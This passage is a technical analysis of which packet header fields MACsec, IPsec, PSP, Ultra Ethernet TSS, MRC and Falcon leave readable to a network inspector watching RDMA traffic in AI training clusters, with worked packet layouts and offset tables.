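However, timestamps don't give a packet count. With MACsec and ESP, an inspector who samples a few packets can use their sequence numbers to calculate how many the sender transmitted in between. PSP has no sequence number, so the inspector has to count every packet or estimate the total from the sampling rate.

Because PSP has no sequence number, it also can't detect replayed packets by itself and depends on the protocol inside it to do so. TCP has timestamps that help detect them. RoCEv2 has only the sequence number in the BTH, which can wrap in under two seconds on a fast link. An attacker could in principle record an encrypted packet and resend it when its sequence number recurs, and the packet's ICV would still be valid.

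PSP has no padding field either. In transport mode it adds 40 bytes to each frame, so the reference transfer appears as one frame of 4,214 bytes followed by 255 frames of 4,198 bytes. The acknowledgements in the other direction are 106 bytes each.

### What the outer source port reveals

Switches spread PSP connections over several paths by hashing the outer five-tuple. The destination port is always 1000, so the sender has to vary the source port.

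Google's reference program calculates the outer source port by combining the two inner ports with XOR. For RoCEv2 this hides very little. Queue pairs 300 and 500, for example, give RoCEv2's own source port the value 51705. The outer port is then

51705 XOR 4791 = 56142

An inspector who assumes that the inner packet is RoCEv2 knows that its destination port is 4791. They can XOR the outer port with 4791 again to recover the inner source port, 51705. Since the IP addresses are readable, the inspector then has the entire inner five-tuple, even if PSP encrypts both inner ports. The acknowledgements have the same outer port, so the inspector can still match the two directions.

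Linux derives the outer port from a hash and scrambles it further to reduce what an attacker can learn, so an inspector can't easily recover the inner ports. But an inspector can still use the outer port to tell flows apart, and may also be able to link a connection's old SPI to its new one when the key changes, because the port doesn't depend on the key.

PSP also happens to work with switches that hash the queue pair. These switches read bytes 47 to 49, which in a PSP packet hold the lower three bytes of the SPI. Those bytes stay the same as long as the connection keeps its key, so a switch that reads fixed positions would keep each connection on one path until the next key change, unlike with ESP. A switch that first checks for port 4791 would fall back to hashing the outer five-tuple, which also works.

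### What the ICV covers

In Google's reference program, the ICV covers the PSP header and the whole inner packet, including any part the sender leaves readable. It doesn't cover the outer IP and UDP headers.

The UDP checksum can't protect the UDP header from deliberate changes because it doesn't use a key, and the reference program sets the checksum field to zero. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, however, write that the checksum protects the header.

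As with ESP, switches can update the IP header in transit. An attacker with access to a cable can also change it, and could change the outer source port so that switches send a connection along a busier path. The attacker can't change the crypt offset or the readable inner fields without being detected.

### The crypt offset

The crypt offset is the number of 4-byte units, counted from the end of the IV, that the sender leaves unencrypted. The field has 6 bits, so the largest value is 63, or 252 bytes. MACsec's confidentiality offset allows only 30 or 50 bytes.

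Google's *psp-open-source project*, which includes the specification and the reference program, gives three example settings: 1 for transport mode, 6 for a tunnel with IPv4 and 11 for a tunnel with IPv6. All three end just after the inner ports:

- Transport mode: ports 4 = 4 bytes, or 1 unit
- IPv4 tunnel: IP header 20 + ports 4 = 24 bytes, or 6 units
- IPv6 tunnel: IP header 40 + ports 4 = 44 bytes, or 11 units

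In transport mode the IP header comes before the PSP header, so the same setting works for IPv4 and IPv6. A mismatch like the one that exposes extra fields under MACsec can therefore occur only in tunnel mode.

The table lists the smallest setting that exposes each field, found by counting through the headers of the reference packet. Each setting also exposes every field in the rows above it.

| Field | Transport | Transport with cookie | IPv4 tunnel | IPv6 tunnel |
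|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner UDP ports | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Operation code and partition key | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Destination queue pair | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Packet sequence number (end of the BTH) | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Remote memory address | 7 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Memory key | 8 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| Total message length | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |

A setting of 0 hides all of these fields. In transport mode without a cookie, a setting of 1 adds little for RoCEv2. It confirms that the destination port is 4791 and shows the source port, which the inspector may already have inferred from the outer one. With a setting of 4, the inspector can read the queue pair and sort packets by connection, even if the sender sprays them over many source ports. With a setting of 5, the inspector can also read the sequence number, which the PSP header lacks, and use it to estimate traffic from a sample.

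The sender can't choose individual fields to leave readable, because the readable part always starts at the beginning. To show the message length, it also has to show the remote memory address and the memory key, which come before it. Exposing these values is less dangerous than in unencrypted RoCEv2, where an attacker could use them to forge a write. Under PSP, a forged packet also needs a valid ICV, which an attacker can't calculate without the connection's key. But an attacker could still use the exposed values to forge a write if the receiving card also accepts unencrypted packets for the same queue pair.

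A setting of 9 also exposes some gradients, because the 255 packets after the first have no extended header and carry gradients in the 16 bytes after their BTH. In a 16-bit format, those bytes hold eight values per packet, or about 0.4% of the data. At the maximum setting of 63, each of these packets would expose 116 values, or nearly 6%.

A fixed setting of 9 wouldn't work for acknowledgements. The inner part of a RoCEv2 acknowledgement is only 28 bytes (7 units) long, and Google's reference program skips any packet shorter than the offset. Every packet has its own crypt offset field, so a sender could in principle use 9 for the first packet of a message and 5 for everything else, but the reference program applies one setting to all packets of the same kind.

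Of the fixed settings, 5 looks like the best fit for an operator who wants readable RoCEv2 headers. It exposes the whole BTH in every packet but no gradients or memory keys. It might also help with packet trimming, because the receiver could tell from the BTH which packet to request again, though it couldn't authenticate the BTH.

### The virtualization cookie

A PSP header can include an 8-byte virtualization cookie after the IV. Cloud providers run many tenants' virtual networks on the same machines, and they can use the cookie to identify the network a packet belongs to. An inspector who could read the cookie might be able to tell tenants apart, which isn't always possible from IP addresses.

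The crypt offset is measured from the end of the IV, so the cookie takes up the first two units of the offset. Each setting in the table above therefore rises by two, and Google's example settings become 3, 8 and 13. With a crypt offset of 0, PSP encrypts the cookie, but the flag and the header length still show that the packet has one.

An operator who adds a cookie but leaves the offset at 1 would unintentionally expose the first half of the cookie and hide the ports. Removing the cookie but leaving the offset at 3 would also expose the operation code and partition key.

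Linux doesn't support the cookie yet. Its header file fixes the PSP header at 16 bytes, with a comment deferring support for optional fields.

### Google's reason, and whether it applies to RoCE

Google added the crypt offset for its own monitoring. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh write that a sender can leave part of the TCP header readable so that the network can sample and inspect packets. They call this a critical feature "enabling proper attribution of traffic to applications" and say it isn't feasible with IPsec. Google's 2024 slides also list monitoring individual flows inside the network as one of PSP's goals.

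This works with inner ports because many applications use known port numbers. RoCEv2's ports don't identify an application, so to attribute RDMA traffic to a training job, the operator would need the queue pair number and a record of which job uses it. Leaving that number readable requires a setting of at least 4. The number helps an outside inspector only if they can see the same record.

No public documentation appears to recommend a crypt offset for RoCE. The settings from 3 to 9 are derived from the positions of the fields, and no vendor or cloud provider seems to have published a configuration that uses them. Google's example settings leave nothing readable past the ports. Its reference program treats RoCEv2 like any other UDP traffic, but its test packets contain filler rather than RDMA headers.

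Some hardware builders also question the offset. In the Intel part of the slides on netdevconf, a list of points for designers of encryption hardware includes "Crypto offset, good/bad?" without an answer.

PSP's offset is useful to an inspector because they can read it at byte 44 of any packet and know where the ciphertext starts. ESP has no such field. If the operator lowers the offset, the inspector will see the change in the next packet but can't do anything about it from the cable.

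### Should IPsec have had this feature instead?

Google's choice of a new protocol led to a dispute in May 2024, when Jakub Kicinski posted a first set of patches for PSP on the Linux networking list. Paul Wouters, a contributor to the IETF, replied that he was surprised. He wrote that Google had approached the IETF, and that people there had suggested it talk to the IPsec working group because the two protocols were so similar. He understood that Steffen Klassert was already working on extending IPsec with the features PSP needed, including an offset to reveal ports.

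Klassert (2024) confirmed this on the list six days later and announced a draft, WESPv2, published that day. He noted that other protocols, including PSP, could use WESPv2's packet format, but that the draft relied on IPsec's usual key exchange and didn't define a way to derive keys as PSP does.

The work has since continued as Enhanced ESP. The October 2025 draft, IETF's *EESP* (2025), took the term "crypt offset" directly from PSP. The latest version is from August 2026. In it, Klassert, Antony and Hopps (2026), in *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, define a packet that starts with an 8-byte base header:

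| Field | Size (bits) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility bit | 1 | Lets ESP and Enhanced ESP share a UDP port |
| Version | 4 | Identifies the packet format |
| Reserved | 3 | Always zero |
| Options length | 8 | Length of any options that follow |
| Session ID | 16 | Divides one association into several |
| SPI | 32 | Identifies the association |

An inspector can read all of these fields. The session ID matters most, because an operator could give each inner flow its own value. The inspector could then separate the flows within one association, which ordinary ESP prevents. Klassert and colleagues mention load balancing as one possible use of such an identifier.

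The crypt offset is an option that follows the base header. If the sender leaves it out, Enhanced ESP encrypts the whole inner packet. With a positive offset, switches and monitoring equipment can read the start of the inner packet, and possibly also the field that gives its type, which Enhanced ESP moves from the end to the front.

A full 64-bit sequence number follows, unless the two ends agree to leave it out, as they may in a data centre whose other protocols already detect replayed packets. Equipment in the middle must not act on the sequence number, because only the two ends know which optional fields are present. An inspector could probably still recognise it, because it rises steadily from packet to packet.

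Enhanced ESP would resolve Google's complaint about visibility but only partly resolve its complaint about memory, because memory use depends on how the receiver gets its keys. Klassert and colleagues allow Enhanced ESP to use another protocol's key derivation, so a network card could combine their packet format with PSP's device key. They consider the session ID and crypt offset enough to cover PSP's uses.

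PSP still has a practical advantage on existing networks. Enhanced ESP normally follows the IP header directly and will have a new protocol number, so switches that can't read the session ID would have the same trouble balancing load as they do with ESP. PSP's outer UDP header works with switches operators already own. Google also uses PSP in production, and the Linux kernel includes it, while Enhanced ESP is still a draft, and its August version expires in March 2027.

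### PSP in Linux and in network cards

Linux supports PSP only for TCP, according to the Linux 7.1 documentation and the general kernel documentation as of August 2026. Linux also always sets the crypt offset to 0, so an operator who relies on Linux's PSP support can't choose to leave inner headers readable.

The kernel has no software version of PSP, so both servers need a network card that supports it. Google avoided this problem with SoftPSP, a program that lets its older machines communicate with newer ones. Software PSP performs poorly at high speed, though. Li's software version for Linux reached only 54% of TLS's throughput when no packets were lost. Li tested without hardware support, so the tests couldn't measure the main benefit Google designed PSP for.

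Linux leaves the key exchange to applications. Its documentation suggests that two programs could start an ordinary TCP connection, agree on keys with TLS and then switch the same connection to PSP. An inspector who watches from the start would see the TCP ports in the first packets. If the sender has to retransmit data it first sent before the switch, it also sends that data unencrypted. An operator can avoid this exposure by exchanging the keys over a separate connection.

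None of this protects RDMA data, which bypasses the kernel. With Linux's current PSP support, a cluster could encrypt the TCP connection over which two servers exchange memory keys and queue pair numbers, but the servers would then send the same values unencrypted in every RoCEv2 transfer.

Encrypting RoCE with PSP has to happen entirely on the network card. The first Linux patches for PSP came with a driver for NVIDIA's cards, and Intel announced in July 2024 that it would add PSP to its own driver, both for transport mode only. NVIDIA lists PSP among the encryption methods that its ConnectX-9 accelerates, but that doesn't show that the card can apply PSP to RoCE traffic. The clearest case of PSP protecting RDMA is Google's own transport, Falcon, which replaces RoCEv2's transport headers with different ones.

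## What do the newer AI transports leave readable?

RoCEv2 has no built-in encryption, so operators have to add it with a separate protocol. Newer transports change both the headers and how operators can protect them. Ultra Ethernet has a built-in encryption layer, TSS, which leaves a group identifier and a packet counter readable. MRC, which OpenAI uses to train its largest models, appears to have no encryption, and its packets contain more information than RoCEv2's. Google's Falcon runs inside PSP.

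### Ultra Ethernet before encryption

Ultra Ethernet is an open standard from a consortium of more than 100 companies. It keeps Ethernet and IP but replaces RoCEv2's transport headers with two new ones, which normally follow a UDP header with destination port 4793. The packet delivery header, usually 12 bytes long, contains a sequence number and the identifiers of a temporary connection. Ultra Ethernet has no queue pairs. Instead, two network cards open a temporary connection with the first data packet and close it when it is no longer needed. The semantic header, usually 44 bytes long, specifies where the receiving card should put the data.

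The semantic header contains a 24-bit **job identifier**. As Hoefler and colleagues explain, the receiving card uses it to check that the sender may use a buffer, and in parallel jobs also to find the right process. The header contains it even in client-server traffic, which doesn't need it for addressing. On an unencrypted Ultra Ethernet fabric, an inspector can therefore read the job identifier from a single packet. RoCEv2 has no such field, so an inspector has to work out from addresses and timing which queue pairs belong to the same job.

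The semantic header can also contain labels that a communication library gives its messages. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) suggests including the sender's rank, which is its number within the job, and a tag made up of a communication group and a message count. An inspector could then learn from one packet that rank 300 of a certain job was sending its 5,000th message to a particular receiver. Libraries don't have to follow this suggestion, and the simplest of the standard's three feature sets doesn't support such tags in hardware.

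### What TSS encrypts

TSS can encrypt both new headers and the data. Its designers mainly wanted to reduce the number of keys that network cards store. With PSP, the receiving card calculates keys when it needs them, but the sender still has to obtain and store one for each connection. TSS instead gives one key to a group of cards, called a **secure domain**. A management program decides which cards belong to the domain, sends them the key and replaces it periodically.

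The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) defines TSS in the main specification, and later versions have barely changed it. The consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.2 Release Notes* (2026) list one correction to the sample code for calculating keys. Its *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.3 Release Notes* (2026), from July, list one clarification about a mask that cards combine with the nonce.

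Suppose server A sends the 1 MiB of gradients over Ultra Ethernet, again with 4,096 bytes of data per packet. With IPv4, UDP and the specification's most secure setting, each packet has this layout:

| Part | Size (bytes) | Position | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | 0–13 | Yes |
| IPv4 header | 20 | 14–33 | Yes |
| UDP header, with the entropy value as source port | 8 | 34–41 | Yes |
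| Header type, flags and association number | 1 | 42 | Yes |
| Secure domain identifier | 3 | 43–45 | Yes |
| Epoch | 2 | 46–47 | Yes |
| Packet counter | 6 | 48–53 | Yes |
| Packet delivery header | 12 | 54–65 | No |
| Semantic header, with the job identifier | 44 | 66–109 | No |
| Gradients | 4,096 | 110–4205 | No |
| ICV | 16 | 4206–4221 | Yes, but it looks random |
| Frame check sequence | 4 | 4222–4225 | Yes |
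| **Total** | **4,226** | | |

All 256 packets of the transfer are the same length. In RoCEv2, the first packet of a message is 16 bytes longer than the rest, and an inspector can notice this even through MACsec, IPsec or PSP. In Ultra Ethernet, the first packet isn't longer, because every packet carries the full destination so that the receiver can accept them in any order. An inspector may still notice the end of a message, because the last packet is shorter if there isn't enough data to fill it.

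### The readable fields

**Header type (5 bits).** This value shows that the packet uses TSS. A card can send encrypted and unencrypted Ultra Ethernet traffic at the same time, and an inspector can tell them apart by header type.

The **association number** (1 bit) identifies which of two keys the sender used. When the management program replaces the key, it signals every card in the domain to switch, and the epoch and packet counter return to zero. An inspector with several taps would see the bit change across the domain at about the same time.

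The 24-bit secure domain identifier is probably the most informative field for an inspector. The specification describes two ways to run training jobs: an operator can create a separate domain for each job or put several jobs in one domain. With separate domains, the identifier reveals almost as much as the encrypted job identifier would if it were readable. The inspector can list the IP addresses that use it and so learn which servers work on the job and when it starts and ends. Sharing a domain hides the boundaries between jobs but lets every card in the domain obtain the keys for all of them.

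A 32-bit **source identifier**, which identifies the sending card within the domain, can follow the domain identifier. It makes the header 4 bytes longer. Without it, TSS uses the source IP address instead, so an inspector learns little from the field that isn't already in the IP header.

**Epoch (16 bits).** A card that restarts without a saved packet count could repeat a nonce, so it has to get a new epoch from the management program before it sends again. The operator can use one epoch for the whole domain or a separate one for each card. If each card has its own, an inspector who sees a card's epoch rise may be able to infer that that card has restarted.

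The 48-bit **packet counter** goes up by one for each packet a card sends in the domain, whatever the destination. The specification calls the epoch and this counter together a "time-stamp counter", although the counter doesn't measure time. If an inspector samples two packets from server A with counts of 5,000,000 and 9,000,000, the card sent 4 million packets between them, containing at most about 16 GB of data. The inspector needs only one tap for this, even if the card spreads its traffic over many paths. The count includes acknowledgements and doesn't show how much went to each receiver.

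With UDP, the 16-bit **entropy value** is the source port. For most bulk traffic, the sender can change it with each packet to spray packets over many paths. For traffic that has to arrive in order, the sender keeps it constant, so an inspector can tell the two kinds apart. Hoefler and colleagues note that acknowledgements carry the same entropy value as the packets they acknowledge. If this value is the acknowledgement's own source port, an inspector with taps in both directions could use it to match some acknowledgements to their packets.

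An operator can also run Ultra Ethernet directly over IP, with a 4-byte entropy header instead of the UDP header. The entropy value is in the same place as the UDP source port would be, so switches that hash those bytes can still use it.

The consortium's threat model excludes side-channel attacks that use the readable header or patterns in the encrypted data. TSS is therefore not meant to hide traffic volumes, group membership or the timing of training steps.

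### How the operator sets the boundary

The operator sets two offsets for each secure domain, both in units of 2 bytes and both measured from the first byte after the UDP header. The **cipher offset** counts forward to where encryption begins. Counting through the headers gives these settings:

| Cipher offset | Readable after the UDP header |
|---|---|
| 6 | TSS header only (the most secure setting) |
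| 12 | Packet delivery header as well |
| 34 | Semantic header as well, including the job identifier |

As with PSP, the operator can't expose a later field without exposing everything before it, so leaving the whole semantic header readable also reveals the sequence numbers and connection identifiers. A fixed setting of 34 would also expose the first 24 bytes of data in some small messages, because their semantic header is only 20 bytes long, even though the specification requires cards to encrypt all data. Because of that requirement, TSS has no equivalent of the integrity-only modes in MACsec and ESP.

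With TSS, the two ends store the cipher offset, and the packet doesn't contain it. An inspector would have to ask the operator for the offset or test whether the bytes after the TSS header look like a packet delivery header, for example by checking for sequence numbers that rise steadily. PSP includes the crypt offset in every packet, where an inspector can read it.

The **authentication offset** counts backward to where authentication begins. With IPv4 and UDP, a setting of 8 reaches the start of the source IP address. The traffic class, length, hop counter and header checksum, which switches may need to change, come before that address, so the ICV can cover both IP addresses and the UDP ports without covering the congestion marks. It also covers the entropy value, so the ICV check fails if an attacker changes that value to move packets onto a busy path. PSP does not protect its outer source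 port this way.

### Keys and how long they last

In the simplest mode, every card in the domain encrypts with the domain key itself. In cluster mode, each card calculates its own key from the domain key, the epoch, its IP address or source identifier, and optionally some bits of the packet counter. An inspector can read all of these except the domain key, so anyone with that key can calculate every card's key and decrypt all the traffic in the domain.

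The consortium considered limits from 2²⁷ to 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on assumptions about the attacker. With the frame size above plus Ethernet's 20 bytes of preamble and gap, each packet takes about 85 nanoseconds to send at 400 gigabits per second. A card sending at that speed would reach the lower limit in about 11 seconds and the higher one in about 34 minutes.

If the management program replaces the domain key, the inspector sees the association number change and the counter restart. Cards in cluster mode can also change their own keys as the packet counter rises. These changes don't appear in the header, so the inspector can count packets without interruption.

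TSS leaves replay protection to the packet delivery layer, which has to close an encrypted connection after about two billion packets. A single connection filling a 400-gigabit link would reach this limit in about three minutes. With the most secure setting, an inspector can't see the network cards close the connection and open another.

### Congestion marks and trimmed packets

Switches have no TSS keys, so the ICV can't cover the congestion marks they write. The specification leaves DSCP unauthenticated for the same reason.

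Trimming also removes the ICV, which creates a further problem. The receiver can still decrypt the start of the packet, because AES-GCM encrypts each byte by combining it with a byte from a stream calculated from the key and nonce. The receiver can tell which key and nonce to use from the TSS header, which is still readable in a trimmed packet. In EANTC's test, a switch cut packets to 206 bytes, which would leave room for every header in the table above.

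The receiving card may either drop the trimmed packet or decrypt what remains and pass it on, marked as unauthenticated. If it decrypts the packet, it can use the sequence number to request the missing data, but it must not write anything to memory or open a connection.

An attacker who flips a bit in the ciphertext of a trimmed packet also flips the matching bit in the decrypted header. They could use this to change the sequence number and cause a needless retransmission, but not to corrupt the gradients.

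The specification also forbids cards from counting trimmed packets as failed ICV checks. A card that records too many failures must drop all packets in the domain and alert the management program. If trimmed packets counted as failures, an overloaded switch could interrupt a training job.

### MRC and packet spraying

Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) extends RoCEv2. OpenAI developed it with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA and released it through the Open Compute Project in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), all of its largest clusters of NVIDIA GB200 machines use MRC, including those in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers.

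An MRC sender changes a 32-bit entropy value with each packet. The value is split between the UDP source port and the IPv6 flow label. The receiver returns it in its acknowledgements along with any congestion mark, so the sender can identify the busy path. If a packet is lost without being trimmed, the sender stops using its path until test packets show that the path works.

The clusters also divide each network card's bandwidth among several parallel networks, called planes. In an example from Araujo and colleagues, an 800-gigabit card connects to eight planes at 100 gigabits per second each, and each leaf switch has 256 links to spine switches. If each queue pair uses 128 entropy values, or 16 paths in each plane, a tap on one leaf-to-spine link would catch packets from only about one in sixteen of the queue pairs that send through that leaf, and less than 1% of each one's packets.

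The inspector can still measure the connections that the tap catches. If one queue pair fills an 800-gigabit card with packets of about 4,200 bytes, it sends roughly 24 million packets per second, and the tap would see about 190,000 of them. The sequence number returns to zero about every 0.7 seconds, so the tap gets easily enough samples for the inspector to follow it and calculate the total. The inspector needs more taps to measure the other fifteen in sixteen connections.

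### The route in the IPv6 header

MRC can use ordinary ECMP hashing, but OpenAI and Microsoft turned off dynamic routing in their clusters and let the sender choose the exact route. They use IPv6 segment routing (SRv6), which puts the route in the packet's destination address. Each MRC packet then has two IPv6 headers, an outer one containing the route and an inner one containing the receiving card's address.

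The outer destination address starts with a 32-bit prefix, followed by 16-bit numbers that name the switches along the way. Each switch does the following:

1. It checks that the first number after the prefix is its own.
2. It removes that number by shifting the rest of the route 16 bits to the left.
3. It looks up the new address in a fixed table to find the right output port.

Suppose the two leaf switches have the numbers 101 and 117, the spine has 205, and the last part of the route to server B has 9. Using a prefix reserved for examples, the address changes as follows:

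| Cable | Outer destination address |
|---|---|
| Server A to first leaf | 2001:db8:101:205:117:9:: |
| First leaf to spine | 2001:db8:205:117:9:: |
| Spine to second leaf | 2001:db8:117:9:: |
| Second leaf to server B | 2001:db8:9:: |

An inspector can directly read only the part of the route still ahead of the packet. This is the whole route on the first cable and only the destination on the last.

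The entropy value supplies the rest of the route. It stays in the packet because the receiver has to return it to the sender, and the shifting doesn't affect it. Under SRv6, it is a compressed form of the route, including the plane and the link from the first leaf to the spine. An inspector with the operator's numbering plan can therefore reconstruct the whole route from a packet on any cable. With ECMP, they would also need to know each switch's hash function.

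### What MRC keeps from RoCEv2

*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* describes a packet format that keeps UDP port 4791, the BTH and the extended header with the memory address and key, but changes some of the headers' contents. The operation code begins with 0101, which distinguishes MRC from ordinary RoCEv2. Cards that use ordinary RoCEv2 can't communicate with MRC cards. With two IPv6 headers and no extension headers, the BTH starts at byte 102 instead of byte 42, so an inspector's software has to look for it there.

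Several changes make unencrypted MRC traffic easier to interpret than RoCEv2:

- Every data packet contains the memory address and key, not just the first packet of a write, so an inspector can start watching in the middle of a message.
- A new bit in the BTH marks retransmitted packets. An inspector can leave these out and avoid counting the same gradients twice.
- Acknowledgements list which packets have arrived and can include the total number of bytes received, so an inspector may be able to read the volume of traffic from a single one.
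- Cards can announce which of their ports have failed. These messages go to a reserved queue pair number, 2, so they are easy to find.

MRC also has separate DSCP values for data, retransmissions and control packets. These would stay readable even if the operator encrypted everything after the outer IP header. But MRC turns off priority flow control, so inspectors have no pause frames to observe for this traffic.

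### Encrypting MRC

MRC appears to provide no encryption. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* lists MRC's mandatory and optional features and its new headers, none of which encrypts data or adds an ICV. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention encryption either. MRC's designers took packet spraying, selective acknowledgements and congestion control from Ultra Ethernet, but apparently not TSS.

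An operator could still add encryption outside the transport. Hop-by-hop MACsec would hide both IPv6 headers, including the route, from a tap. IPsec between the network cards would have to leave the outer IPv6 header readable because the switches need the route. An inspector could then see where each packet was going and which switches it still had to pass through, but not the queue pair or sequence number.

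IPsec would also conflict with two of MRC's features, sending packets over many paths and trimming them. Packets that take hundreds of different paths can arrive far out of order, so a small replay window, such as the 64 packets in NVIDIA's example, would reject many of them. The operator would have to enlarge the window or turn off the replay check. ESP has no rules like those of TSS for using a trimmed packet whose ICV is missing, so the operator would probably have to do without trimming.

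### Falcon inside PSP

Falcon is Google's hardware transport for RDMA and other traffic. Software still requests RDMA operations, but Falcon takes over the work of RoCEv2's transport, such as ordering packets and resending lost ones. PSP then encrypts the result. On the cable, the headers come in this order:

Ethernet, IP, UDP, PSP, Falcon, RDMA, data

An inspector can always read the first four, including PSP's SPI and timestamp. Falcon's connection identifiers and sequence numbers come after the PSP header, so an inspector can read them only as far as the crypt offset reaches. An offset of 0 hides the identifiers, the sequence numbers, the RDMA header and the data.

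Increasing the offset exposes the Falcon header first, then the RDMA header. The settings that expose RoCEv2's queue pair or sequence number don't apply to Falcon, because its fields are in different positions.

If the offset hides Falcon's sequence numbers, the inspector has no readable packet count, unlike with TSS or ESP. A sender that spreads one Falcon connection over several paths has to vary a value in the outer headers, which the inspector can read.

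### Which encryption goes where

Rambus, a company that sells encryption circuits to chip makers, matches each method to a part of the network in Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*:

| Part of the network | Encryption |
|---|---|
| Inside an Ultra Ethernet fabric, even one spread over long distances | TSS |
| RoCEv2 traffic, virtual networks and control traffic | IPsec |
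| Long-distance lines and links between data centres | MACsec |

The article gives a vendor's view. It promotes Rambus's products for TSS and says they can run at up to 1.6 terabits per second. The products are designs that other companies can build into their network cards, so their speed doesn't show that any cluster uses TSS. The article names no operator that follows this division, doesn't mention MRC or Falcon, and recommends IPsec for RoCEv2 without giving measured speeds.

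## What does each choice take away from an inspector?

An inspector who taps a cable protected by MACsec, IPsec, PSP or TSS normally can't read the gradients, and under most settings can't read the RDMA headers either. But none of the four hides packet lengths or timing by itself, and the inspector can learn a lot about a training job from those alone.

The table shows which fields an inspector can read. It assumes RoCEv2 over IPv4 on a routed fabric, MACsec without a confidentiality offset, PSP in transport mode without a cookie, and TSS at its most secure setting. The servers' network cards apply IPsec, PSP and TSS. The number after "PSP" is the crypt offset. The TSS column describes Ultra Ethernet traffic, which has its own equivalents of the RDMA fields.

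| Field | No encryption | MACsec, on the cable | MACsec, at a switch | IPsec transport | IPsec tunnel | PSP 0 | PSP 1 | PSP 5 | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IP addresses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Outer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DSCP and ECN | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Outer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ports or entropy | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Outer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
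| Operation code | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Destination queue pair | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sequence number | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Message length | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Packet length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Packet counter | None | Per link | None | Per association | Per association | None | None | None | Per card |

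"Outer" means the inspector can read a value in the added header, which may differ from the original. The last row covers only counters that the encryption adds, so the BTH's sequence number has its own row. PSP adds a timestamp instead of a counter.

With MACsec, the inspector's position matters more than any setting. With the other three, a tap and a mirror port show the same fields.

### Stacking MACsec over an end-to-end method

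An operator can encrypt from server to server, for example using PSP with a crypt offset of 0, and also run MACsec on every cable. MACsec then hides the IP addresses, outer port, SPI and timestamp on the cable. Each switch removes the MACsec encryption, so a mirror port there shows the PSP packet with those fields readable and the RDMA headers and gradients still encrypted.

When used together, MACsec hides the server addresses from a tap, and PSP hides the gradients from anyone who controls a switch. An inspector who relied on a mirror port to read RDMA headers under MACsec would lose access to them once the operator added PSP.

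Stacking also protects fields that an end-to-end method can't authenticate. MACsec's ICV covers the entire frame, so an attacker on the cable can no longer add false congestion marks, although a compromised switch still can.

The counters an inspector can read also depend on where the inspector connects. When IPsec runs inside MACsec, a tap on the cable shows MACsec's packet number for all traffic in one direction of the link. The mirror port shows the ESP sequence number for each pair of servers.

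### Packet lengths

The first packet of the reference transfer takes 4,174 bytes without encryption. Each method adds a fixed number of bytes, which an inspector who knows the method can subtract:

- MACsec: 4,174 + 24 = 4,198, or 4,206 with the optional channel identifier.
- IPsec transport: 4,174 + 36 = 4,210.
- IPsec tunnel: 4,174 + 56 = 4,230.
- PSP transport: 4,174 + 40 = 4,214.
- MACsec over IPsec transport: 4,210 + 24 = 4,234.
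- MACsec over PSP transport: 4,214 + 24 = 4,238.

The TSS frame of 4,226 bytes doesn't belong in the same comparison because Ultra Ethernet's headers have different sizes to begin with.

On a stacked link, frame lengths may suggest whether IPsec or PSP is under MACsec. Full-size frames of 4,218 bytes, with an occasional one of 4,234, fit IPsec transport. Frames of 4,222 and 4,238 bytes fit PSP. The lengths aren't conclusive, because a hidden 4-byte VLAN tag would make the IPsec frames as long as the PSP ones.

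Lengths also reveal message sizes, because the first packet of each RoCEv2 write is slightly longer than the rest. When several connections share a link, their packets mix, so the inspector can't measure a message by counting packets from one long frame to the next. But mixing doesn't change the proportion of long frames. If one full-size frame in 256 is longer, the average message has 256 packets, or 1 MiB of data.

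### Packet counters as evidence

An inspector can use a readable counter to work out how many packets a sampling tap skipped, or to check whether a tap that is supposed to record everything missed any. With MACsec, every frame under one key crosses the same cable, so a missing number suggests that the tap dropped a frame. With IPsec, a missing number may instead mean that the packet took another path or was lost before it reached the tap.

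The counters in MACsec, ESP and TSS count a retransmitted packet again. The BTH's sequence number, readable at PSP offset 5, repeats when the card resends a packet, so it better measures how much distinct data the card sent.

Counters are weaker evidence against the operator, who holds the keys at both ends and can produce a valid ICV for any number. The operator can easily overstate traffic by skipping numbers, because an ESP receiver accepts gaps. Understating traffic is harder because the sender would have to reuse numbers under the same key. That would break AES-GCM's protection, and a tap could expose it by catching two different packets with the same number. The operator could also move traffic to another association, but those packets would have a different SPI. A counter is therefore better evidence that traffic stayed below a total than that the operator sent that much.

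### A ring all-reduce among eight accelerators

Suppose eight accelerators, each in its own server, have each calculated 2 GB of gradients, and the training software combines them with a ring all-reduce. Server A sends only to B, B only to C, and so on, with H sending to A. The software divides the 2 GB into eight chunks of 250 MB and proceeds in two rounds:

1. In each of seven steps, every accelerator sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own gradients to it. After the seventh step, each accelerator has one chunk containing the sum from all eight.
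2. In seven more steps, the accelerators pass the finished chunks around the ring until each has all of them.

Each accelerator sends 14 chunks in total:

2 × 7/8 × 2 GB = 3.5 GB

That is about 854,000 full packets, which take about 71 milliseconds on a 400-gigabit link. Suppose also that each accelerator uses four queue pairs to its neighbour, writes the data in 1 MiB messages, and repeats the exchange once a second. An inspector has taps on all eight servers' cables.

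**With no encryption**, the inspector can draw the ring, because the IP addresses show that each server sends bulk data to exactly one other. The queue pair numbers show four connections between neighbours, the extended header gives the message length, and the bursts show a step every second.

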